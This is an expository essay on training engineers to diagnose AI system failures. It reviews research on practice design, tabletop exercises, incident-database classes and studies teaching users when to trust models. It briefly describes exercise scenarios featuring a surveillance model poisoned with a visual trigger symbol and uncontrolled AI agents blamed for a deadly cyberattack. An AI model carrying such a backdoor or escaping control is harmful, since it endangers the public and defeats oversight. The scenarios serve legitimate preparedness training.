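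Each group had only ten pilots, which is very few even for a difference as large as nine landings against two. Most came from one airline. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of light aircraft into the predictable group to balance the groups. They tested everyone straight after the practice, so we don't know whether the difference would have lasted a month. The varied group's practice also differed in order, in conditions and in how much the instructors gave away, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

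### How much variety to use, and when

Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) tested whether variety in training always helps, even when everything is mixed from the start. They wrote their report, *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, for the Dutch ministry responsible for aviation, and the FAA later republished it. The participants were 76 volunteers, not pilots, who played a computer game at home. They flew a spaceship and disarmed mines by pressing a sequence of keys, which was different for each of the three kinds of mine. One group practised one kind at a time, another began that way and moved on to mixtures, and the third practised all three kinds mixed together throughout.

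When mines of all kinds then appeared in random order, the group that had practised one kind at a time made more mistakes on the opening step. Landman and colleagues point out that these players knew how to carry out each procedure but had never had to choose one. But when a new kind of mine appeared, whose procedure left out a familiar step, the players with fully mixed practice made the most errors, significantly more than those who had practised one kind at a time.

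The second result deserves less weight. The design accidentally gave the players who practised one kind at a time practice in switching between the procedures that the new mine combined. A week later, all the differences between the groups had disappeared, perhaps because the earlier test had given everyone some mixed practice. The task of pressing keys in order is also very different from working out why a system failed.

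The distinction between choosing a procedure and carrying it out is still useful, because an engineer has to know both how to replay a saved input on an older model version and when a replay is worth doing. Landman and colleagues recommend repetition early and variety later. For AI failures, that could mean practising replays and trace reading until they are routine, then mixing the causes so that learners have to decide which check to run. Grouping cases by cause can easily undo this, because trainees in a week entitled "Retrieval failures" know where to look before they open the first trace.

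Medical research supports mixing cases when the skill being taught is choosing a diagnosis. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) taught beginners to read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Some practised on one diagnosis at a time, while others practised on tracings for different diagnoses mixed together. On new tracings, the mixed group named the right diagnosis just under half the time, compared with about 30% for the other group. Of the experiments on variety described here, this one comes closest to the engineer's task, because the learners had to look at a record and say what was wrong. But they had all the evidence on one sheet, while an engineer has to gather it.

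When cases are mixed, learners have to work out for themselves what separates one diagnosis from another. Mamede and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, taught these differences directly. Availability bias is the tendency to favour an explanation that comes easily to mind, such as a disease the doctor has just seen. Hospital residents practised using distinguishing features to tell apart diseases with similar symptoms. The researchers later exposed them to one disease, then gave them patients who seemed to have it but had another. Residents who had studied the distinguishing features of those diseases made this mistake in diagnosis less often than residents who had not.

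The two chatbot cases with the old delivery charge are an example of the same idea. A team that has just spent a week on a faulty search index will probably suspect the index again next time, but an engineer who knows that the retrieved passage shows whether the index is at fault can drop a mistaken suspicion within a minute.

### Is there a general skill of diagnosis?

Medical educators have argued for decades about whether people can be good at diagnosis in general. If they can, an AI team could train on almost any cases and expect to do better on causes it had never seen. Lubarsky and colleagues hold that doctors' expertise lies mainly in knowledge of particular diseases. If expertise in AI failures likewise lies mainly in knowledge of particular faults, the team could not expect that improvement.

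Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, is a prominent advocate of training in general habits. On this view, many wrong diagnoses come from biases such as settling too early on one explanation, and doctors can learn to stop and ask what else could cause the symptoms. The best evidence for such training comes from outside medicine. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single session against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. The students' timetables determined whether they took the session before or after a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and they did not know that the case and the training were connected. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the worse option, which the evidence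 seemed at first to favour.

That is transfer to a problem that looked nothing like the training and depended partly on what had caused earlier failures, but it is a single decision about a single case. Similar advice has done less well in medical trials. *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) found that medical students taught to watch for particular biases diagnosed no better than students without the lesson.

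A general routine for pilots did not show a benefit either. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* describes a three-step procedure for any surprise, "Aviate Breathe Check". In an experiment with 25 airline pilots, it had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort. With so few pilots, the experiment may have missed an effect, and a routine for staying calm differs somewhat from one for finding causes.

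The opposing view goes back to *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), in which Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed doctors working through simulated patients. Doctors whom colleagues considered outstanding did not use a noticeably different method from the rest, and success on one case was a poor predictor of success on the next. Later studies have typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the same doctors' scores on two cases. A correlation of 0.2 means that performance on one case accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance on another. Educators call this case specificity, and they usually explain it by the fact that a doctor may know a lot about heart disease and little about liver disease.

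The weak correlations don't rule out a general ability, because luck or a single misread detail can decide the score on one case. Averages over many cases agree much better, which matters for designing a test. But a doctor who knows about more diseases would also have a higher average, so the correlations can't show whether any such ability is a way of thinking or broad knowledge. Mamede's experiment is better evidence that knowledge matters. In it, residents were taught facts about particular diseases, without a lesson on bias, and they became less biased about those diseases.

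Research on repairing equipment suggests a middle position that both sides have left out. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive Task Analysis and Innovation of Training*, describe a course for technicians in the Dutch navy. It taught them to troubleshoot in a fixed order of steps and to divide each system into parts by function, so that they could find the faulty part before looking inside it. They solved about twice as many faults as technicians with the traditional training, and took less time. Because the course combined general steps with a map of the specific system, the experiment doesn't show how much either would have achieved alone.

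Gick and Holyoak's hint shows that a general prompt and specific knowledge can depend on each other. They told students only that an earlier story might help, and success rose from 20% to 92%. The hint would have been useless to someone who had not read the story. An incident checklist item such as "Which earlier case had the same pattern?" might similarly help an engineer who has compared enough cases. It would be a weaker hint, though, because the students knew that the answer was in one of three stories, whereas an engineer may have read two hundred incident reports, none of which fits the current failure.

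The navy's approach looks the most promising for causes that no one has practised. The comparable method for the refund chatbot is to check what each part passed on and what the next part received. A course can repeat that procedure in every case while changing the cause. If a damaged model file later produces a fault new to the trainees, they may not recognise it, but they can show that the model received the right text and gave the wrong answer, and that another copy of the model answers the same input correctly. The people who maintain the model files can then take over the diagnosis.

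## Rehearsing an incident as a group: tabletop exercises

Handing a diagnosis to another team, as the trainees do with the damaged model file, takes separate practice. Someone has to know whom to call, what evidence to pass on, and who decides what to do about customers in the meantime. Organisations usually rehearse this in tabletop exercises, and several governments have now held them for AI incidents. A group can complete such an exercise, from the first alarm to the final list of improvements, without finding the cause of the incident.

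### One exercise, step by step

*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical exercise in which participants take roles in an organisation, receive scripted updates as emails or news articles, and are debriefed afterwards.

The table applies this to a version of the refund chatbot whose search step has started picking a page meant for another country.

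| Step | What happens | Who works on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The organiser wants to find out who may switch the chatbot off and how quickly customers get an answer | Nobody |
| Scenario | The organiser writes the story, including the fault in the search step | The organiser, who chooses it in advance |
| Roles | An engineer, the support manager and a lawyer play themselves; the facilitator plays the supplier | Nobody |
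| Message for "Monday, 9:00" | Customers say the chatbot promised them 60 days | Participants can guess, but have no trace to read |
| Discussion | The group decides whether to switch the chatbot off | An engineer may name suspects before the facilitator moves on |
| Message for "Monday, 13:00" | "Our engineers have found that the search step picked the wrong page" | The facilitator announces the cause |
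| Discussion | The group decides whether to honour the 60 days and whom to notify | Nobody |
| Debrief | Participants say what was slow or unclear | Someone may point out that the group had no logs |
| List of changes | The shop needs a weekend contact at the supplier; the support manager will arrange it by Friday | Nobody, unless the list includes better logs |

The announcement at 13:00 lets the lawyer practise deciding about refunds, which would be impossible if the engineers spent the whole afternoon on the search step. It also keeps the later messages from baffling a group that settled on the wrong cause. But it takes away the part of the incident that an engineer would find hardest. In a 2014 paper that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, Edzén criticises exercises because their designers tame a messy problem during planning. Edzén wants participants to do that themselves.

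### What governments and companies have rehearsed

CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, bringing more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together on such incidents. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

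The 60-minute role play that Brennen describes for In-Q-Tel opens after a data scientist has found bias in a deepfake detector. Officials are using the detector to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Because the bias has already been found, the participants only decide what to do about it.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, kept more from its players. Its *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports on an exercise held during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with over 200 professionals from some 70 companies. In the scenario, two separate attacks involve the same AI supplier. Criminals exploit a published weakness in the supplier's office assistant to steal data from a finance company. A state has also poisoned the model behind an airport's video surveillance, so that it behaves erratically when a certain symbol appears in the picture, and a false alarm leads to an evacuation. ANSSI's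 briefing for facilitators explains this, with a warning on every page not to show it to the players. The diagnosis would be demanding, since a group that blamed one intruder for everything would be wrong.

The American research organisation RAND withheld the cause of the incident for half of its exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which about 50 officials, former officials and analysts played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players debated whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or a rogue AI. They thought the best responses to these possibilities were incompatible, because preparing to fight China would rule out the rapid cooperation with China they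 would want against a rogue AI.

In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The players had no records they could use to establish the cause, so they practised making decisions without a diagnosis. This is a useful skill, and practising it also made them want a diagnosis. In every run, some of them called for investment in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks.

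In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the same two-part format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Their scenario specified that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The officials had to work out when this became a national crisis and how to act against a company their own government had funded.

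| Organiser | Stated purpose | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Find ways to share information and work together on AI security incidents | Lessons for the playbook |
| In-Q-Tel | Show why organisations should prepare for AI failures before they occur | No results in the slides |
| ANSSI | Spread good practice, bring AI and security specialists together, explore information sharing | Recommendations from the discussions; counts of participants, companies and press articles |
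| RAND in the US | Learn which judgements, capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis | Notes on the discussions, sorted under those headings |
| RAND in Europe | Help senior officials engage with emerging AI risks | Issues and priorities the officials raised |

Some exercises this year had aims even further from diagnosis. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a one-day exercise at the Pentagon with 14 executives, meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing for the political backlash that might follow an AI catastrophe. Much of the planning is about how to educate members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that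 the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

None of these organisers promised to teach people to find a cause, so not measuring that skill is not a failing. But it is a mistake to cite such an exercise as evidence that an organisation is ready for AI incidents in general.

### What researchers have measured

Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers on tabletop exercises and reviewed 14 that dealt with IT operations or security. Eight described the format in enough detail to classify, and seven of those described a linear format, in which facilitators handed out a prepared series of messages and participants discussed each in turn. The eighth described a format that added cards, and in one exercise participants drew how information moved through an organisation under attack.

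Only three of the 14 papers dealt with assessing people, and one of those was about facilitators' mistakes. The other two looked at how the trainees did. In one, observers and facilitators gave their impressions afterwards, and in the other, observers scored the trainees' behaviour on such things as timeliness, accuracy and completeness. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly by asking participants what they thought of it. This is little evidence for a method that so many organisations use, though Vykopal and colleagues searched only one database, up to July 2023, and will have missed some studies.

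In an earlier and much more positive review, *Game‐based learning*, Angafor, Yevseyeva and He (2020) concluded that tabletop training improves incident response teams' awareness, preparation, strategic decision-making, and technical and other skills. They included literature on commercial products, and only two papers appear in both reviews. An afternoon of discussion could plausibly improve awareness and preparation, but showing that it improves technical skills requires testing them, and most of the papers in the later review lacked such tests.

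Medical educators have tested participants more often, with mixed results. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise with 18 doctors in specialist training. Average scores on a knowledge test went from 63% before to 64% after, while confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Everyone who answered the final survey agreed that a tabletop exercise was an effective way to learn. With 22 answers before the exercise and 13 after, the study could have missed a moderate gain in knowledge. Still, confidence ratings alone would have made the exercise look successful.

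*Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* found that nurses scored significantly higher on a knowledge test after the programme than before. Recognising an infection depends partly on knowing the facts about it, but the test did not measure whether the nurses could work out what was wrong with a patient. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review of disaster training, cites a study by Mirzaei and colleagues in which lectures improved preparedness more when combined with tabletop exercises. A comparison like that can show that the exercises add something to lectures, but not whether another form of practice would have done more good in the same hours.

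In security, researchers have begun to record what teams do during an exercise. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, studied 23 teams, most of them students, who handled simulated attacks on a computer platform. They classified each task, and the emails the team wrote about it, by the kind of thinking involved, from remembering a fact to analysing a situation. Teams whose emails matched the task were more likely to complete it, and each step of mismatch lowered the odds by about a third, but this accounted for little of the variation in success. A statistical model that used the teams' emails and activity logs predicted success better. Given one completed and one missed task, it would pick out the completed one about 80% of the time.

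So a team's records contain information about how well it is working. But Borchers and colleagues predicted success on tasks in the same exercise, and their study had no untrained teams for comparison, so it could not show whether a team that did well would handle its next incident better.

The claim that exercises build readiness can mean that they improve plans, coordination or diagnosis, and the evidence differs for each. The case is strongest for plans. If an exercise shows that nobody has the supplier's weekend number, someone can add it to the plan, and the plan stays better even if every participant forgets the exercise. An organiser can check this benefit by going back to the list of changes a month later. For coordination, the evidence is mostly that participants felt the exercise helped. These reports have some value, because people who have met are easier to call, but to know more,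 researchers would need to compare how trained and untrained teams handled a later incident. There is hardly any evidence on whether exercises improve diagnosis, since most of these exercises gave participants nothing to diagnose with.

### Exercises in which people have to look for evidence

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by engineers at Google, describes a regular role play called the Wheel of Misfortune. One member of the team, the game master, prepares an outage, often based on a real one that newer colleagues weren't there for, and picks people to play the on-call engineers. The game master reads out the alert. The players say what they would do and which graphs they would open, and the game master describes what they would see. They spend 30 to 60 minutes trying to find the root cause while the rest of the team watches.

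This game needs no more equipment than an ordinary tabletop exercise, but the players get most of their evidence by asking for it. An engineer who doesn't think to compare the application's text with the text that reached the model will not be shown the comparison. The game master can also make the exercise too easy. Saying "the graph shows a jump at noon" interprets the graph for the players, and the book allows game masters to steer players away from false leads. Google's engineers recommend the game from experience and do not compare it with other training.

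In a live drill, engineers deliberately put a fault into a running system. The same book suggests taking one copy of a service away from real users, changing its settings so that it misbehaves, and letting trainees work out why. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program instead switches off servers at random in the live service, mainly to check that the service can survive the loss, and the engineers already know what kind of fault to expect.

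A shop could lower the length limit in a test copy of its chatbot and ask a trainee to find out why the refunds are wrong. The trainee would read real traces and run real replays. The traces would include hundreds of irrelevant messages, which nobody would have to invent. The reference diagnosis would be certain because someone planted the fault. The drawbacks are the cost of a working copy and the limited choice of faults. For example, the shop cannot plant a badly chosen reward signal in its supplier's model, so it would need a paper case for that fault.

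A paper exercise can be enough to show who misreads a failure. Au demonstrated this with Boeing 737 pilots in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*. Au tested 16 pilots one at a time in front of a poster of the flight deck, and told them that the research was about the aircraft's alerting system. One guessed the real purpose, which left 15. Au described a normal flight and then the signs of a failure, and the pilots talked through their response using their usual handbook of checklists. None of the five failures had its own warning light, so the pilots had to interpret the signs.

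Au counted 23 errors in choosing a checklist and attributed 20 of them to pilots fixating on a single sign. In the hardest scenario, an engine made banging noises and ran too hot. Pilots who thought the noise mattered most chose the checklist for fire or severe damage, while those more worried about the temperature chose one for overheating. Only one of the 15 pilots found the right checklist, "Engine Limit/Surge/Stall", without help. Another switched to it after Au remarked that the engine was "surging".

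In another scenario, an engine showed no oil pressure as it started on the ground, and four pilots began with the wrong checklist, the one for low oil pressure. Two noticed the mistake because steps such as preparing to land on one engine made no sense for a parked aircraft. A third kept going, reading out the irrelevant steps and skipping them until he reached the one that shut the engine down. Engineers can check a theory in the same way, by asking what else would have to be true if it were right.

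Most of the errors came from the scenario with the banging engine, so the total is a poor estimate of how often pilots misjudge failures. The pilots also had no instruments to watch and no colleague beside them. Au tested the pilots but did not train them, so the study does not show that more sessions at the poster would have helped. It does show how many individual errors a group discussion can hide. If all 15 pilots had sat around one table, the one who recognised the surge would probably have spoken up, and the organiser would have recorded that the group identified the failure.

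### A tabletop exercise that trains diagnosis

Suppose the shop repeats its exercise with new participants. This time, a new length limit in the serving software cuts the refund passage out of the model's input. The facilitator doesn't reveal the cause. The group starts with only the customers' complaints and has to request all other evidence, as when a trainer holds back the record of a case. Each request uses up part of an imaginary hour, roughly in proportion to the work it would take.

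| Request | Cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application's log of one wrong reply | 5 minutes | The search step found the right passage, which gives 30 days; the reply gives 60 |
| Edit history of the refund page | 5 minutes | A colleague corrected a spelling mistake on Monday morning |
| Supplier's release notes | 5 minutes | A new model version came out on Saturday |
| Saved input from an ordinary day last month | 5 minutes | Nobody kept one |
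| Text that reached the model | 15 minutes | It stops before the refund passage |
| 50 replays with the previous serving software | 20 minutes | 1 wrong reply |
| 50 replays on each model version, both with the current serving software | 40 minutes | 44 wrong replies on the old version, 46 on the new one |

All seven requests would take 95 minutes, so the group has to choose. The log, the text that reached the model, and the replays with the previous serving software take 40 minutes and establish the cause. A group that reads the release notes and then compares model versions spends 45 minutes learning that the new version did not cause the failure. It then has time for the text that reached the model, but not for the replays that would confirm the cause.

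Each test should use up as much time in the exercise as it would take at that company. If looking at the model's input takes two days because only the supplier can do it, the exercise should count two days, and participants may decide that the shop needs its own copy. Unrealistic times would teach people to avoid tests that are quick in reality.

Participants write down their suspicions before each new piece of evidence, as in a staged case, but here they do so privately. Otherwise, the most experienced engineer may solve the case while the others go along. The notes also let the organiser notice someone who suspected the right cause at the start but dropped it when a senior colleague blamed the model update.

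The facilitator should hand over prepared written answers without commenting on them, since one careless word can influence the diagnosis, as "surging" did for the pilot. Where possible, the answer should be the log itself, because a summary such as "the text stops before the refund passage" makes the observation for the engineer. Groups will also ask for things the organiser did not foresee, so it helps to have someone in the room who knows the system well enough to work out a consistent answer.

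The group can still practise coordination. It may switch off the refund answers at any point, and every ten minutes until it does, the facilitator reports another batch of customers who were given a wrong promise. If the group restores last week's software before saving Monday's, the facilitator withdraws the requests that depended on Monday's version. A company that also wants its lawyers and press officers to practise could hold a separate session for them, where announcing the cause does no harm.

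At the end, the group names a cause, the evidence for it and the check that confirmed it, or says which check it would run next. The facilitator reveals the answer only after that. In the debrief, the group can go back through the private notes and discuss which request changed people's minds, and whether one that took less work would have done the same.

Nobody has yet shown that this version teaches diagnosis better than an ordinary exercise, but running one is manageable. *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) describes 90-minute exercises in which 24 teams dealt with simulated attacks using 11 imitation tools, including one for searching logs. The instructors gave little guidance, and the teams learned how they had done only in the debriefing. The platform recorded whether each team reached milestones such as blocking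 a malicious website. A course on diagnosis would need different milestones, because a team can block a website without knowing how the malware got in. For the refund case, one could be reading the model's input before blaming the supplier.

Facilitators could also record how well participants reason, revise their views and judge their own certainty. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) outlines an exercise about an AI-assisted influence campaign that would compare three methods of analysis on these measures. One of its planned messages is an "apparent confirmation", which could be useful in the refund exercise too. For example, the supplier might write that other customers have complained about the new model version. A group that has understood its evidence would want to know whether those customers use the same serving software.

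Trainers can adapt published scenarios instead of inventing every one. ANSSI has published its exercise materials in English, and the poisoned surveillance model could become a diagnostic case with fairly little work. Players could ask for the camera images from just before each false alarm, and for a similar number from quiet periods. If they spotted the symbol, they would still have to add it to an ordinary image to test whether it set off the alarm.

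## Training that has been tried on AI failures

Nobody appears to have published a trial that trains people on some AI failures and then tests whether they can find the causes of others. I found none in two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one for work since June 2024 on teaching people to debug machine learning models and one for work since June 2025 on teaching them to diagnose failures of AI agents. The searches did not cover courses run by companies and institutes, so a trial could exist there. But researchers and teachers have tried classes and exercises that teach parts of this skill or something close to it.

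### A class with the AI Incident Database

In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) studied whether exploring past incidents makes students more aware of the harm AI can do. They ran the study in the first lecture of a graduate course on AI and society at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the students came from science and engineering, and 73% had no training in AI ethics.

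The class lasted 80 minutes. Each student received a page of ten incidents, picked one that caught their attention, and answered six questions about it in a word or two each. The questions covered the source of the story, the field, the concern it raised, who was partly responsible, who suffered harm, and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for an incident that was not yet in the database and submitted a report on it. Thirty students completed a questionnaire before the class and again within three days after it.

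Two thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. The questionnaires also included a question about which value most urgently needed attention for people to use AI responsibly.

| Most urgent value | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
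| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

The shift towards safety and accountability could easily be due to chance. Feffer and colleagues ran two statistical tests on it and got p-values of 0.22 and 0.34. The study had no control group, so the class discussion may have mattered as much as the database. Two of the researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to support the project.

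If the shift was real, it may partly reflect what the database contained. Feffer and colleagues suggest that students saw many accidents with self-driving cars and few cases in which anyone faced serious consequences. A class that browsed this summer's additions, about half of which involve scams and other misuse of synthetic media, might form different priorities.

The study tested awareness and did not score diagnosis. Students were asked on a worksheet who was responsible, and gave answers such as "Tesla" and "IBM", but they were never asked for the technical cause. Several wrote "inaccuracy" as the concern that an incident raised, which is a fair answer, but an engineer would still have to find out why the system was inaccurate. After the class, most students still believed that machine learning experts were crucial to preventing harm, but they had no clearer idea of what those experts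 should do.

### Placing a failure in the AI lifecycle

*From Incident to Insight* (Kong, 2026) describes a 75-minute class that does ask about causes. Kong ran it at the Georgia Institute of Technology in autumn 2024, in a responsible AI course for undergraduates from many subjects. Students had to say where in the "AI lifecycle" a failure arose. One of their readings divides this lifecycle into five stages: preparing data, training the model, evaluating it, deploying and monitoring it, and maintaining it.

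| Time | What students did |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Discussed two readings on the lifecycle, which they had read beforehand |
| 15 minutes | In groups of three or four, chose an incident from the AI Incident Database, said what they assumed had gone wrong, and read the reports |
| 15 minutes | Decided at which stage or stages the failure occurred, what its root causes were, which ethical questions people had overlooked, and how better management could have prevented it |
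| 35 minutes | Presented their analysis, with about seven minutes for each group |

Kong's scoring rubric gives up to 100 points across five areas: understanding of the lifecycle, root cause analysis, use of responsible AI principles, presentation, and critical reflection. A group could therefore earn many of the points without getting the cause right.

The article contains no student data. Kong's impression is that students first treated failures as purely technical and later saw weak oversight and poor data management behind them. Kong also writes that they became skilled at identifying the stage of a failure. This is hard to verify because the public reports usually don't establish the cause, and Kong had no other record to compare the students' answers with. Kong complains that students had to rely on those reports without internal documentation. Some incidents were also too technical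 for them, and one session left little time to investigate.

Even with full documentation, it is unclear which stage would count as correct. In the refund chatbot case, a new length limit cut the refund passage out of the model's input. Students could correctly blame deployment, because the limit arrived with new serving software; evaluation, because nobody had tested long inputs; or monitoring, because customers noticed the fault before the shop did. Nearly every failure that reaches the public has got past somebody's tests, so "inadequate validation", which Kong's students often gave as their answer, is almost always defensible.

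A teacher using public incidents can still grade how well an answer fits the evidence. For Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning", a good answer would separate what we can learn from press reports from what only Facebook could have tested. An answer that just asserted that the training data was biased would deserve fewer points, even if it later proved correct.

Kong suggests that later versions use better-documented incidents and open-source tools that let students debug a model themselves. The tools would help more with diagnosis. If the teacher planted the fault, the right answer would be known, and students could run a check instead of arguing about which stage sounds most likely.

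### How practitioners look for faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, watched 18 practitioners approach a problem of this kind during interviews of about an hour each. All had worked for at least three years in industry or public organisations, though four had built a computer vision model only a few times.

In the scenario, an intern has left behind a model that tells blind people which room they are in. The practitioner has to decide whether it is ready for use and, if not, what to fix. The researchers supplied the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and sample images with the model's answers. They also built several faults into the scenario. The training photos came from the Web and showed bright, stylish rooms, while users would take ordinary pictures at home. Other faults involved misleading objects. For example, televisions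 appeared in every training photo of a living room and in no others, so the model could learn to recognise televisions instead of living rooms.

Most practitioners started with the most frequent wrong answers. The more experienced then ruled out causes in order, beginning with the design of the model and simple statistics about the data, and looked closely at the images only as a last resort. The less experienced tended to go straight to the data, which they knew best, and some wrongly assumed that better data could fix every failure.

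The practitioners often missed faults that had not yet produced a visible error. Only two of the highly experienced practitioners worried that the model might fail on users' photos because these would differ from the training photos. Six of the 18 practitioners considered cases in which the model is confidently wrong. Among those with moderate or high experience, 75% discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them.

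Most also skipped a central step in diagnosis, which is to test the theory separately from the fix. They would form a theory, change the data or the model, retrain, and see whether the results improved. Only three described a separate test. One of them suspected that the model associated kitchens with the colour white, and proposed covering everything in a photo that was not white to see whether the model became more confident. Without such a test, an engineer can fix a fault and still misunderstand it. For example, adding 5,000 new kitchen photos might raise accuracy because they include darker kitchens, or just because the model has more photos to learn from.

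All of the 18 had picked up their methods for handling failures from colleagues, blog posts and their own projects rather than from a course. Balayn and colleagues call for specialised training, with exercises built on example workflows and lists of questions to ask, and for an open collection of practices that engineers can add to. Engineers in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) similarly complained that the "toy datasets" in tutorials do not prepare them for real data.

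These interviews covered diagnosis but did not test any training. The practitioners had no code to run and only described what they would do, so the researchers could not see whether someone who missed a fault at first would have found it after a few checks. The more experienced practitioners worked faster and more effectively, but they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Still, the study gives a trainer a good list of things to practise. A trainer could easily build the room model with the same faults and let trainees investigate it. They could practise asking how the pictures in use will differ from those in training, and would have to test each theory before retraining the model.

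### Teaching people when a model errs

The best experiments on training people with examples of AI mistakes aimed to teach users when to rely on a model, rather than to improve awareness, coordination or diagnosis.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) recruited 150 people online to answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. Participants could answer each question themselves or let an AI answer it. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For example, it could answer every question about films correctly and every question about football incorrectly.

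One group of 50 people worked through nine examples, which an algorithm had chosen to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw words typical of the topic and two related questions, one where they should use the AI and one where they should not. From these, they wrote a rule for when to trust the AI. In the test, they had 15 new questions and could reread their rules, but could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A comparison group of 50 had no lesson but could see the AI's answers during the test.

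Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried a similar method with real models. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads, with help from an image recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The lessons described kinds of cases in which people should or should not use the AI, and gave the accuracy of people and of the AI in those cases.

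| Task | Average score without the lesson | Average score with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (2021) | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Traffic lights (2023) | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions (2023) | 75.0% | 74.4% |

The scores in the top row measure how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer's, on a scale of 0 to 100. The lesson made almost no difference to these scores, though the comparison was hard because the other group could see the AI's answers.

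Only 25 of the 50 people who took that lesson wrote down the right rules. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad. One example of a broad rule was that the AI is good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. Those with the right rules scored 62.8 on average, against 53.5 for the rest. Knowing the rules may have helped them, but they may also have been more careful readers who would have scored higher anyway.

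The lesson did not cover two of the AI's topics. On these, the people who took the lesson scored 70.9 and the comparison group scored 72.9. These estimates are imprecise because there were few such questions, but there was little reason to expect a gain. The researchers had chosen at random which topics the AI would fail on, so knowing that it fails on football does not help predict whether it will fail on politics.

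The traffic light lesson worked better. The gain of 5.4 percentage points is about 0.55 standard deviations and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photos.

It is less clear which part of the lesson helped. Another group practised on photos selected by a different algorithm, with feedback but without the descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no lesson. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the gain from the full lesson did not come only from familiarity with the task. But the full-lesson group scored only 2.2 points higher than the practice group. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to 5.9 points for that difference, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

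The lesson had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's short explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain, which would have left people less to learn from the lesson. This could also happen with an AI system that reports its own errors clearly.

Child welfare is a harder setting for such training because it is often unclear whether a decision was right. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate first (*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, 2022). In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised online experiment in which people practised making such decisions with AI predictions. Because the model does not predict exactly what a screener has to decide, *Training Towards Critical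 Use* defines good use of the tool as weighing its prediction against information that the worker has but the model lacks, such as details in a caller's story.

With practice, novices came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. This is encouraging for practice on cases, but it doesn't show that the novices made better decisions for the children, since experienced workers can be wrong too.

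A person can know when a model will err without knowing why. Suppose an image model often misses traffic lights on dark motorways. A driver who knows this can look more carefully at night. An engineer has to find out whether the training data had too few night photos, whether people mislabelled those photos, or whether the software shrinks each image until distant lights disappear. The driver should do the same thing whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different repair. To tell them apart, the engineer could check the labels, run the model on full-size images, and retrain it with more night photos.

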